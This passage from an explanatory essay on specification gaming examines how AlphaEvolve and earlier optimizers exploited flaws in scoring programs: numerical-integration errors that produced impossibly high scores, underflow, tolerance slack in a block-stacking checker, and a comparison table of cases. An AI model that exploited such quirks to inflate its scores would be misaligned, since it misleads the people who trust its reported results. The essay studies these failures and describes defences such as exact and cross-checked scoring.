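More recent searches use language models to write the candidates. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, an evaluator runs and scores the results, and the model then rewrites from the high scorers.

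The clearest numerical exploit occurred on the first problem the researchers tried, which was to find how large the overlap between a function and a shifted copy of itself can remain for every shift between 0 and 1, relative to the square of the function's total area. Earlier work had proved that the answer lies between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring program estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always found a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and received an "impossibly high" score. Such a result is easy to recognize because no function can truly score above 0.411.

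The same weakness appears in a simpler integral. Suppose a program estimates the area under a function between 0 and 1 by averaging its values at 100 evenly spaced points. A function made of spikes of height 1 and width 0.0001, one at each point, has a true area of 0.01, but the program reports 1. An optimizer can exploit this error just by finding spikes that inflate one integral more than another.

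Georgiev and colleagues did not rerun this problem with a better scoring program. They say they would now restrict the candidates to bounded step functions with fixed step sizes, an approach that improved the known bounds on several related problems. This works because a computer can calculate the integrals of such functions as finite sums, exact apart from rounding. The overlap changes linearly between neighbouring multiples of the step size, so a program can find its minimum by checking only those multiples and the ends of the range.

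The case supports the argument better than Foerster's does, because the search found the quirk repeatedly without anyone supplying it. However, the quirk was an error in approximating an integral, like the Euler method's error in Sims's simulator, rather than a property of the number format, so more digits would not have helped.

Precision matters on other problems in the same work, including one that asks for a function that stays non-negative beyond a certain distance from zero. The score depends on where the function last changes sign, and the candidates multiply a polynomial by the bell curve exp(−πx²). Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point scoring program, which they call "leaky", with a slower, more reliable one that uses exact fractions. They do not report a specific exploit here, but underflow could allow one. In float32 with flush-to-zero, exp(−πx²) becomes zero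 beyond about x = 5.3, so a scoring program that multiplied the two parts would find no sign change there, whatever the polynomial did.

An optimizer might also exploit tolerances. When searching for arrangements of non-overlapping spheres that all touch a central sphere, the researchers accepted a total overlap below about 10^-20. In 64-bit arithmetic, numbers just below 2 are about 2 × 10^-16 apart, so a nonzero overlap that small requires more precision. The researchers could then prove that an exact arrangement exists close to the approximate one, which makes the tolerance harmless. The result raised the best known number of spheres in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. For sets of points on a sphere whose averages match those of the whole sphere, they accepted an error of 10^-8 and left the proof that an exact solution lies nearby to future work, so those results remain candidates.

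Other checks calculate the score in two ways. For a problem about overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues calculated the areas with a geometry library and confirmed them by dense sampling. For a problem about polynomials, they used a coarse set of sample points during the search and a finer one afterwards. A candidate that exploits the errors of one calculation is unlikely to exploit those of a different one, but a check made after the search doesn't stop the search from wasting effort on such candidates.

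AlphaEvolve also left one available quirk unused. The problem was to stack n blocks so that the top one reaches as far as possible over the edge of a table. The true maximum is H/2 block lengths, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The published scoring code allows for rounding with a small tolerance, ε. It requires the centre of mass of the whole stack to lie at least ε behind the table's edge, but lets the centre of mass of the blocks above any given block extend ε beyond that block's edge. Using both limits in full would give an overhang of almost

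H/2 + ε × (H − 2).

For four or more blocks, H is greater than 2, so a physically impossible stack could have scored above the true maximum. AlphaEvolve's program instead computed the textbook solution and moved the whole stack back by 2ε to stay within the rules, giving up about εH in score.

AlphaEvolve did not use the quirk, although it was in the code, the program's own formula referred to the tolerance, and doing so would have raised the score. The gain would have been tiny, and AlphaEvolve reached the textbook solution after one or two iterations, so a longer search might have used the slack. Still, the example contradicts the claim that a search will always settle on the best score. A language model that recognizes a problem can go straight to the known answer without testing the limits of the scoring program.

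### The cases side by side

The conclusion that any reachable and rewarded quirk is a resource therefore needs two qualifications. First, an optimizer may pass over a quirk if the gain is small or the search stops early. Second, a quirk in the scoring program is a resource only for raising the score. Feldt's programs, for example, would have destroyed a real aircraft.

The cases also differ in how stable they are across hardware. The Euler method and a coarse numerical integral are part of the source code, so their errors should be almost the same on any computer that follows IEEE 754. Foerster's quirk came from a compiler setting that the network's code does not show, and Thompson's came from the physics of a chip, which the logic diagram does not show. In the table, "false" means that the score rose without a real improvement.

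| Case | Was the quirk present? | Was it reachable? | Was it rewarded? | Is it stable on other hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster, float32 underflow | Yes, at the scale he chose | He supplied it | Yes, with real accuracy | No, the nonlinearity needs flush-to-zero |
| Thompson, coupling between cells | Yes | Yes, through small improvements | Yes, with a working circuit | Doubtful: 7% loss elsewhere on the chip, no second chip tested |
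| Thompson, integrator error | Yes | Yes, by wiring input to output | Yes, false, until he recalibrated | Depends on the integrator |
| Feldt, overflow | Yes | Yes, with a large enough force | Yes, false | Probably, with the same number format |
| Sims, Euler method | Yes | Yes, by fast twitching | Yes, false | Probably |
| Cheney, long time steps | Yes | Yes, with fewer cells | Yes, false | Probably |
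| Freiburg team, Q*bert bug | Yes | Yes, through a sequence of moves | Yes, in game points | Probably, with the same version of the game |
| Hodjat, order of rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, with correct answers | Probably, with the same logic engine |
| AlphaEvolve, numerical integration | Yes | Yes, with irregular functions | Yes, false | Probably |
| AlphaEvolve, stacking tolerance | Yes | Yes, but unused | Slightly, false | Probably |
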